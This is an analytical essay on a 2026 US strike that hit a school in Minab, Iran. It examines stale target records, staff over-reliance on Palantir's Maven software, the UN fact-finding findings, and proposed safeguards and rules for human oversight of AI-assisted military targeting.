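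Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. *The Decoder* cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, when the site already had its walls and painted playground, and an analyst who looked closely might have noticed the school. *The Decoder* also writes that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so a site labelled as part of it was likely to rank high. That ranking may have been sensible for the naval facility described in the record.

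It is unclear what part Claude, the language model then in Maven, played in the strike. *Military Times* reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance, and *The Decoder* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report shows that Claude suggested or ranked the school. A target list can contain a wrong entry whether a model, a simple filter or an officer ranked the targets.

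### Human error and reliance on Maven

The first detailed account of the cause, published in March, attributed the strike mostly to human error rather than software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, but people had chosen this one in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures, and had either missed the changes on the ground or failed to add them to the database.

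Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare far more pictures than a human staff can, and a simple internet search might have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

This account of where the error began is convincing. Nobody has reported that Maven's image recognition mistook the school for a naval building, so its accuracy at spotting vehicles has little bearing on the case. But Albergotti's sources were largely describing how the military normally prepares such a strike. The full Pentagon investigation had only begun that month, and officials involved later described what staff had done with the bad record.

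Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. The officials did not know why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting weak intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

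Palantir has an interest in saying that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but two people familiar with its contracts said the same. They added that users often understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. Even when a contract specifies who must maintain a database, a tired officer may believe the software has checked something it hasn't.

Both accounts can be true. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, and others may then have checked it less carefully because they thought Maven would catch such problems. The software could still have worked as Palantir intended. Relying on Maven in this way would be an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff apparently trusted a warning function that they did not have.

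It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. A staff working from spreadsheets would have drawn on the same database and could have made the same mistake. But a slower staff might have prepared fewer targets and had more people handle each file. Albergotti himself warns that automation increases the number of strikes and so could lead to more deadly errors.

The two accounts lead to different advice about software. If the main problem was a lost note, the military should connect its databases and have programs search for changes automatically. If staff also stopped checking because they trusted Maven, another program could lead them to check even less, unless they know what it examines and what they still have to check themselves.

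### Which checks could have stopped the strike

Correcting the database would have been the simplest way to prevent the strike. An analyst had noticed the changes seven years earlier, so the military needed only to enter the note into the right system. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. The correction would also have reached everyone who used the database later, however rushed they were.

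**Preparing the target list** offered a weaker chance to catch the error. This step includes checking how well each target fits the aims of the operation, and a Guard naval facility fitted them well. Taking hours instead of minutes would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to look at the site. The speed is worrying mainly because it left fewer chances to look.

Target vetting is an optional process for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this process at Minab. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Compulsory vetting might have prevented the strike if Central Command skipped the process, but not if analysts had already vetted and approved the site. In that case, the military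 would need to find out what evidence they used.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work. More rules will achieve little if too few people know how to follow them.

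A review of civilian harm looked more promising, because its purpose was to find out who lived, worked or studied near a target. The Biden administration had built up the Pentagon's teams for this after the Kabul drone strike of 2021. They mapped where civilians were, assessed who might be present and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Their review was optional but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the staff across several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

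If ten people split 1,000 targets and worked 12-hour days for a week, they would have about 50 minutes for each target, which is enough to search for a school's website and examine a recent picture. One person reviewing all 1,000 would have about five minutes for each. That might be enough for an obvious case, but not if the reviewer also had to write up the result.

Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because, officials said, commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning and operations. Restoring the nine posts alone would therefore not have been enough. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. A review probably had a better chance of doing so than the other late checks, because it did not have to start from the military label. Even a reviewer who thought the school was merely next to the target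 could have suggested striking when the classrooms were empty.

Central Command has since shown more interest in civilian harm mitigation. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the command was working to improve it, and the command held a symposium on the subject in October. His statement and the symposium don't indicate how many people now do this work.

The final look at the target, 24 to 48 hours before a strike, could also have exposed the mistake. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice an anomaly normally send the target for analysis by software that compares satellite pictures almost pixel by pixel. It is not known whether anyone requested this for Minab. Reviewers therefore have to notice something odd before they request the tool that is best at detecting it, and a reviewer with only an old picture and a matching record had little reason to ask. Running the comparison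 on every fixed target would remove this weakness.

The later approvals probably offered little protection. Lawyers and the commander could have asked when the latest picture was taken, and an answer of "2019" might have made them stop. But if they had only a summary of the record, they had no evidence against it. A missile crew at sea had even less chance of recognising a school from its coordinates.

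After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work. The same person said the feature had already caught some anomalies. There is no public figure for how many real problems it misses or how many harmless records it flags.

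The software would have had a good chance of detecting the school if it had access to the 2019 note, a recent picture or the school's website. If it had examined only the main database, it might have found a consistent description of a naval facility. Some targeting experts want software to compare military records automatically with public services such as Google Maps, and people to review the discrepancies. This is sensible because the software would then use information from outside the military's own records.

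A small team could probably handle the false alarms, but Central Command's one remaining civilian harm specialist could not. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are outdated, and a tool finds eight of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 that are current. It would produce about 58 warnings. If each took an hour to investigate, five people could check them all in a 12-hour day.

A more serious danger is that reviewers will stop looking for problems that the tool doesn't flag. Suppose they used to find six of the ten outdated sites themselves, so four got through. If they now rely entirely on a tool that finds eight, only two get through. If the tool finds five, five get through, and the command is worse off than before. At Minab, some of the staff seem to have relied on a tool that wouldn't find any outdated sites.

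The military could estimate this by testing reviewers with and without the feature on sites whose use has changed. The school in Minab would be a poor test case, since the developers presumably had it in mind. The military would also need to test whether the tool's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Military Times* cites an experimental Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. A tool like that would be worse than no tool if staff skipped their own checks because of its stated confidence.

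### The UN findings and the American response

In September 2026, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base next door.

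The mission called the strike indiscriminate and said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It did not accuse the United States of knowingly attacking children. In its view, the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly, which went beyond negligence. The same report accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity during their crackdown on protesters.

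Bloomberg's account supports the finding that verification was poor, but the evidence for recklessness is less clear. Staff who thought Maven would flag stale records may have been careless without knowing the danger. But the military had known for years that its target data could be badly out of date. Commanders who knew this and still skipped the usual civilian harm review may have understood the general risk, even if nobody suspected this particular building.

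According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the United States had information suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. Bloomberg does not mention this information. It might be compatible with the stale record, since an analyst who believed the building was a Guard facility would find a commander's presence there plausible. But it would also mean that somebody was considering recent information about the site shortly before the strike, and that the military missed another chance to check who was there.

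The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the American government rejected them. A White House spokesperson said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators had sent Washington three letters and received no reply.

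The US government's statements have been inconsistent. President Trump first said, without evidence, that Iran had hit the school. In May, Cooper acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with American strikes. In June, Trump said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), Jeremy Scahill, a journalist who spoke to survivors and relatives, said the United States had announced no compensation for the families.

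Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, described plans to withhold it until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon kept describing the work as unfinished.

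Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections. *A Fehér Ház tagadja, hogy Rubio és Hegseth is dobbantana* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444, cites a *Washington Post* report that Trump was considering replacing Cooper, who had ordered the inquiry. By early December, the Pentagon appeared not to have released the inquiry's report.

The United States has been more open about another attack from the same war, an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three of the soldiers' families on its investigation. The Army has not published that report either, but CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* draws on a heavily redacted copy of nearly 400 pages. An inquiry into Minab may contain more secrets about how the United States chooses targets. That could justify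 redacting parts of the report, but not refusing to tell the Minab families whether the United States accepts that it killed their children.

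## What human oversight should consist of

### The rules in force

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on human control, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It covers, for example, a missile whose image-recognition model picks out enemy ships. It does not cover a planning program that uses the same model to list ships for an officer, because she decides what to do with the list. Policymakers have mostly presumed that such software preserves human judgment, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this presumption flawed.

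The directive also leaves "appropriate" undefined. The advocacy group ARI, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a similar warning from an expert, Tsotniashvili, that officials can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the department in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version. Yearly reviews would help keep the rules current with the technology, but they would also give officials a regular chance to drop any safeguard that slows operations.

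The law of war applies whatever software an armed force uses. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and "feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including military needs. Technology changes what is feasible. In 2003 no staff could have compared old and new satellite pictures of 1,000 sites in an afternoon, but a force that has software to do this will find it harder to defend a strike based on an old record.

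States must also review new weapons, and new "means or methods of warfare", to check that they can use them lawfully. This duty comes from a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether advisory software counts. A program that only informs people resembles a map or a pair of binoculars, and counting every such aid would mean legal reviews even for spreadsheets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways nevertheless want mandatory reviews of decision-support software. It would be sensible to decide by the purpose of the output, so that a program that nominates people or buildings for attack would need a review, while one that forecasts fuel use could go without. Targeting programs would also need a new review after any major change, because a supplier can replace the language model inside Maven without changing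 how the screen looks.

American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where armed forces may use AI in the kill chain, as Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That could be true even if a commander approved a list without looking at the evidence. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth pushed for faster adoption of AI and told officials to write into AI contracts that the department may use the products for any lawful purpose. Such a contract prevents the supplier from imposing limits beyond those in the law.

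Congress has at least ordered testing. Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027, with rules on performance, documentation, testing and ethics. The Pentagon must assess every major system by January 2028, 22 months after the strike on Minab. Maven almost certainly counts as a major system, which the act defines as one that has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other departmental work, and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.

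The section does not require anyone to check how well people review a model's recommendations. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team, and that officer's job includes spreading the technology. The current officer, Cameron Stanley, called Maven "revolutionary" in a video that Palantir posted. He may still run honest tests, but outsiders would trust the results more if somebody else ran them. The act allows this, because the Pentagon may count assessments by other federal agencies.

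### What Congress may add

The annual defence act is the most likely place for new limits, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee wants the 2027 act to extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists target development, the choice of weapons and operational planning among the uses covered. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the extension would be a "big change". He said the many specialists on a conventional planning staff check one another, whereas nobody can easily see how an AI model reached its plan.

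Senator Mark Kelly's proposal has a narrower aim, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe as ensuring that people keep authority over lethal force. Representative Don Beyer has similarly said that no machine should have the power to decide to kill someone "on its own". These are reasonable limits on autonomous weapons, but they would probably not have saved the school in Minab, since people had authority over that strike. The House committee's wording comes much closer to addressing the problem, though the Pentagon would still write the requirements.

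The House passed its FY 2027 defense policy bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and the Senate had by then failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In early October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still described the final act's content as undecided.

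Congress has also struggled to learn what it is supposed to oversee. In the first week of the war with Iran, NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the House defence committee's leaders did not know how the military was using AI there. The 2026 act requires more information about autonomous weapons, including the department's legal analysis, as Lawfare notes. The same information about targeting software would be useful.

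On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but can't amend bills, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two other policy institutes and a university (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). None represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the members didn't hear a response from either. The commission added the *+972 Magazine* investigation of Lavender to its record.

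In May, Stanley (2026) gave the Pentagon's side to the House Armed Services Committee, testifying that Maven's builders studied how people make decisions and designed tools to "amplify human judgment". He reported four times as many users and eight times as much daily AI data consumption. If both figures cover the same people, each user was consuming about twice as much as before. That is evidence of how heavily staffs rely on these tools, but not of how carefully they check the output.

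### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain has broader rules on paper. Since November 2024, the Ministry of Defence's rulebook, JSP 936, has covered AI across defence, including planning software, and made senior officers responsible for its safe use. NATO's members agreed on six principles in 2021, including clear human responsibility and the ability to trace how a system works. These are political commitments that let each country decide how much checking a target needs. That discretion matters more now that NATO has bought its own version of Maven.

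Governments at the United Nations have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons and much less time on software that advises people. The General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024, but its resolutions don't bind governments. In early September 2026, 128 governments met in Geneva to approve a report that could lead to a treaty. Kenneth Roth, a campaigner who used to lead Human Rights Watch, writes in *AI weapons systems are already here* that American and Russian lawyers weakened a provision requiring people to review targets developed by AI before a strike. The lawyers would presumably describe their changes differently, but the episode still suggests that a strong international rule on target review is unlikely soon.

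### Ten safeguards

No published trial seems to have tested whether any of the following safeguards prevents wrong strikes. The evidence comes from accidents, experiments on reviewers and the experience of other professions. Some of the figures for how long the safeguards take are rough assumptions.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named accountable officer | Everybody assumes that somebody else checked | Weak; ships and aircraft have captains and still have accidents | Seconds to sign, longer to look at the evidence first |
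| A source the system did not use | Reviewers repeat the machine's mistake | Fairly strong, from the Vincennes and Patriot accidents | Minutes for a stored picture, hours for a new one |
| Expiry dates on target records | Old records stay on the list | Long practice with aircraft navigation data; untested for targets | About 30 minutes per site per year |
| A limit on targets per reviewer | Staff approve targets without looking | Indirect; time helps only people who have good evidence | More staff or fewer strikes |
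| Planted errors | Reviewers lose concentration and nobody notices | Airports use the method in baggage screening | About 4 percent more cases |
| Rival options and uncertainty | The software narrows the choice or sounds too sure | Mixed; stated confidence can be badly wrong | About 2 minutes per extra option |
| Logs and readable reasons | Nobody can trace a mistake | Strong for records of events, weak for a model's stated reasons | Almost none for automatic logs |
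| Testing in realistic conditions | The software fails in new surroundings | Good; tests revealed Maven's weaker results outside deserts | Weeks before use, none per target |
| Incident reporting | The same mistake happens again | Good reputation in aviation, less consistent in medicine | Minutes per report, plus investigators |
| Civilian harm mitigation teams | Everybody starts from the military label | Plausible, but nobody has published a measured effect | Up to an hour per target |

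### Fresh evidence about the target

The ICRC wants designers to make sure that users can check an output against another source, but sources that the software did not use are becoming harder to find. If Maven already contains every picture and report, a reviewer who opens one may only be rereading the evidence behind the recommendation. A command could keep one source out of the software, such as the newest satellite picture, and ask an analyst to describe the site from it before she sees the software's label.

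Answering first is not enough, since the students in the simulated drone mission did so and still often deferred to the robot. But they had to rely on memory, while the analyst would still have her picture on the screen.

A second reviewer also does not solve the problem if both reviewers have the same file. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, which helps to find tumours that one of them overlooks, but not tumours that the image does not show. The second reviewer of a target should therefore look at different evidence, even if this means that each reviewer spends less time on any one source.

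If target records had expiry dates, analysts would recheck old ones before anyone reviewed a strike. Aircraft navigation data normally expire after 28 days, so crews know when theirs are out of date. Buildings change more slowly, but if 2 percent of sites change their use each year, about 18 percent of ten-year-old records will be wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Among 1,000 targets with records that old, that is roughly 180 errors, compared with at most 20 if analysts have checked every record within the past year. Checking 10,000 sites a year at 30 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time analysts, which seems a small staff for a force that can fire 1,000 weapons in a day.

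Expiry dates on records can also stop more errors than extra reviewers can. In the earlier example of 100 errors, half of them caused by outdated records, three reviewers let about 50 through. If expiry dates prevented 40 of the 50 errors caused by outdated records, a single reviewer would let only 20 errors through.

People had reportedly reviewed the school building in Minab several times without correcting its record. An analyst who can renew an entry with one click may do the same, so renewal should require a recent picture, its date and a short statement of what the building is used for now. This requirement may not be enough, because staff can fill in a form without doing the check. Deaths fell sharply in the hospitals that first tried a surgical safety checklist, but researchers found no clear improvement after Ontario introduced checklists across the province.

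Thousands of records could lapse just before a war, and a tired staff might then renew them all in a weekend. Spreading the renewals over the year would reduce this risk. An expired target should stay off the list unless a commander personally restores it and gives a reason. She may need to do this when a site is firing at her troops.

Civilian harm mitigation teams first consider the people at a place instead of its military label, but they can help only if commanders involve them, which did not happen at Minab. A new rule should therefore give the team the right to see every planned target near civilians and require the commander to answer its objections in writing. To judge whether the team is worth its cost, the military could count how often its objections changed a strike and later check whether the objections were right.

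### Keeping reviewers alert

Limiting the number of targets per reviewer is the most direct way to address hurried approval. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, one person can do 16 in a 12-hour day, and reviewing 1,000 targets in a day takes 63 people. If 20 people with Maven can match the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell, adding 63 reviewers would make a staff of 83, about 4 percent of the old cell. A force could therefore review each target far more carefully and keep most of the labour savings.

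The right limit would vary with the target, since a reviewer might confirm an isolated radar in ten minutes but need half a day for a building in a town. A single limit could also tempt commanders to split one strike among several reviewers to keep each under it. It would make more sense to set a minimum time for each kind of target and to reject any review that lacks the required evidence, however long it took.

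Planting errors among the recommendations tests how well reviewers catch them. In airport security, software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they noticed. Experiments on visual search help explain why this is useful, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the earlier example, a reviewer who handled 50 recommendations a day saw one real error every two days. Two planted errors a day would raise that to five errors every two days and add about half an hour to her shift.

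They would also give her command evidence about *c*, the share of wrong targets that its people catch. The command badly needs this number, and nobody outside the armed forces knows it. If 20 reviewers each saw two planted errors a day for five days, they would produce 200 results. If they caught 140, their true catch rate for planted errors would probably lie between 64 and 76 percent.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the real ones. A reviewer who spots every lorry labelled as a tank may still miss a clinic that a ten-year-old record lists as a military site. There is also a risk that somebody strikes a planted target. Software could remove planted targets before they reach the orders, but a fault in that software might kill people. Running the test on a copy of the system that can't send orders would be safer, although reviewers may then guess that they are being tested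 and try harder.

For plans and forecasts, software should show several options and how uncertain it is about them. One option should always be to wait and gather more information, with an estimate of the harm the delay could do. Showing several options partly answers critics who say that software limits what a commander can consider, although options from one model can share the same mistake. A confidence percentage can also mislead more than having no figure, as with the experimental Air Force program whose stated confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Developers should display a confidence figure only after comparing it with results in similar conditions.

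### Tracing and reporting mistakes

The inquiry into the Vincennes could correct the crew's mistaken memories only because the ship had recorded its radar data. A good log would show in minutes whether anybody vetted the school in Minab. It should record who opened which evidence and when, what the software recommended, and which version of the software made the recommendation.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Investigators should have it, but a model's written reasons may differ from what produced the answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise this and want suppliers to declare such limits. A page of fluent reasoning could even make a busy reviewer more likely to accept a bad recommendation. She would learn more from a list of sources with their dates, where "picture taken in 2019" might stand out.

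The two authors would also name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target. This would address confusion like that at Minab over who was checking for outdated records. But the captain of the Vincennes was clearly in charge of his ship and still did not know the aircraft's correct altitude. If one general signs for 1,000 targets in a day, her signature on each adds little. A signature is more useful when it certifies a specific claim, such as that the officer has seen an image from the past month showing no sign of civilian use. Different people could answer for the record, the software and the final decision.

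The House bill would set up a programme to report and fix problems with the Pentagon's AI, from development to operations. In a well-known model from aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. NASA does not punish anyone itself, which gives people a reason to be honest with it. Hospitals have copied the idea with less consistent results, often because staff report many problems that nobody has time to fix.

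Holding officers accountable can discourage them from reporting mistakes. An analyst who expects a reprimand may say nothing about the wrong target she nearly approved. The military could protect people who report near misses and still discipline those who skip a required check. It would also have to ensure that reports reach the people who can act on them, which did not happen with the 2019 note about the school in Minab.

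Realistic testing can prevent some of these incidents. Testers should use new terrain, missing data, decoys, tired reviewers and records that are years out of date. They should test the staff and the software together, because good software can still make a staff less careful. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional centres for testing weapons and new technology, which might host these tests. Testing takes weeks, and commanders will object to waiting for a better model. Testers must still repeat some of the tests after every change of model, or the Pentagon will be relying on results for software it no longer uses.

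### Different oversight for labels, predictions and advice

Target labels are the easiest output to oversee because people can check whether they are correct. A command can inspect a random sample of labels every week, report the error rate to its staff, and stop using the target lists when the rate gets too high. It should also record every threshold change and remeasure the error rate after each one. A trained analyst with a clear live picture may be enough to check a label on a vehicle in open desert, but an analyst checking a label on a person should have evidence beyond a resemblance to known fighters.

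Nobody can check a prediction of intent in the same way before acting on it. The staff can instead ask whether a response would make sense even if the prediction were wrong. In the example of the neighbouring army, the chance of an attack after a mobilisation could be anywhere from 4 to 44 percent. Suppose that being caught unprepared would do 100 units of harm, and that cancelling leave would do 3 units but prevent all of that harm. Cancelling leave is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 3 percent, as it does across the whole range. An equally effective measure that does 20 units of harm is worthwhile only above 20 percent, so a commander who orders it is relying on a more precise estimate than her staff has. Analysts should also write down each forecast and score it later where they can.

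Strategic advice needs the most time and the least automation. Limiting the number of targets per reviewer doesn't improve it, and new satellite images can't show whether a threat will frighten a government or enrage it. Human advisers should write their own options before reading the model's, so that they don't start from its list. They should then ask the model the same question many times, varying the wording and stated preferences, and show the leader all the answers, because they may differ. A model is probably more useful here for criticizing a plan than for writing one.

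### Uses to exclude

Some decisions are so dangerous that perhaps no amount of review is enough. Nuclear use is the clearest case, because a mistake could kill millions and nobody could undo it. There has also never been a nuclear war between great powers on which to test a model. Even if software wrongly recommended a launch in only one alert out of 1,000, a country with 50 alerts a year would have a 63 percent chance of at least one such recommendation within 20 years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A president might reject it, but she could have only minutes to decide and no independent evidence.

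Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That leaves open whether software may recommend their use. A stricter rule would forbid such recommendations and bar machine predictions of intent as evidence that an attack is under way. It would exclude systems like VRYAN, the Soviet model that treated falling national strength as a sign of danger. It could still allow software in warning radars, which track objects that obey physical laws.

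There is also a case for forbidding strikes on people based only on a score, because even a seemingly accurate classifier can wrongly flag many people when fighters are rare. People should also judge whether civilian deaths would be excessive, as the ICRC insists, although software may estimate the number of deaths. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* urges allied governments to agree on which judgements to reserve for people before they fully integrate the systems. It argues that today's oversight can't work at machine speed and that governments should redesign it instead of abandoning it.

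The main objection to restraint is that it gives the enemy an advantage. Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting as one of the areas where AI helps. Military theory partly supports him, since a side that observes and decides faster can act before the other has adjusted. If a missile launcher will drive away in six minutes, a 45-minute review lets it escape, and it may then be used to kill people elsewhere.

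The reply is much weaker for fixed buildings. Planners can verify a naval base months before a war, and yearly checks of its record need not delay the first strike. Most of the safeguards in the table also take place before or after the decision, and they require extra staff and money more than extra time. Even apart from the people killed, quickly hitting the wrong building wastes a missile and leaves the real threat in place.

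For nuclear weapons, the advantage of speed is doubtful. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait for better information, and it gains little if its software recommends a rash response sooner than the enemy's does. It would benefit from excluding machine advice on nuclear use even if no rival did the same. This is fortunate, because verifying what software a general consults would be much harder for inspectors than counting missiles.

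Excluding other uses could become a disadvantage if the technology improves. William Bender, a retired lieutenant general, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it will be hard to loosen restrictions in time as better tools arrive. Lawmakers could address this by putting the duty to verify and the few outright bans into law, and leaving review times, expiry dates and test standards to a directive. The Pentagon could then relax a limit on targets per reviewer if tests with planted errors showed that reviewers caught just as many mistakes without it.
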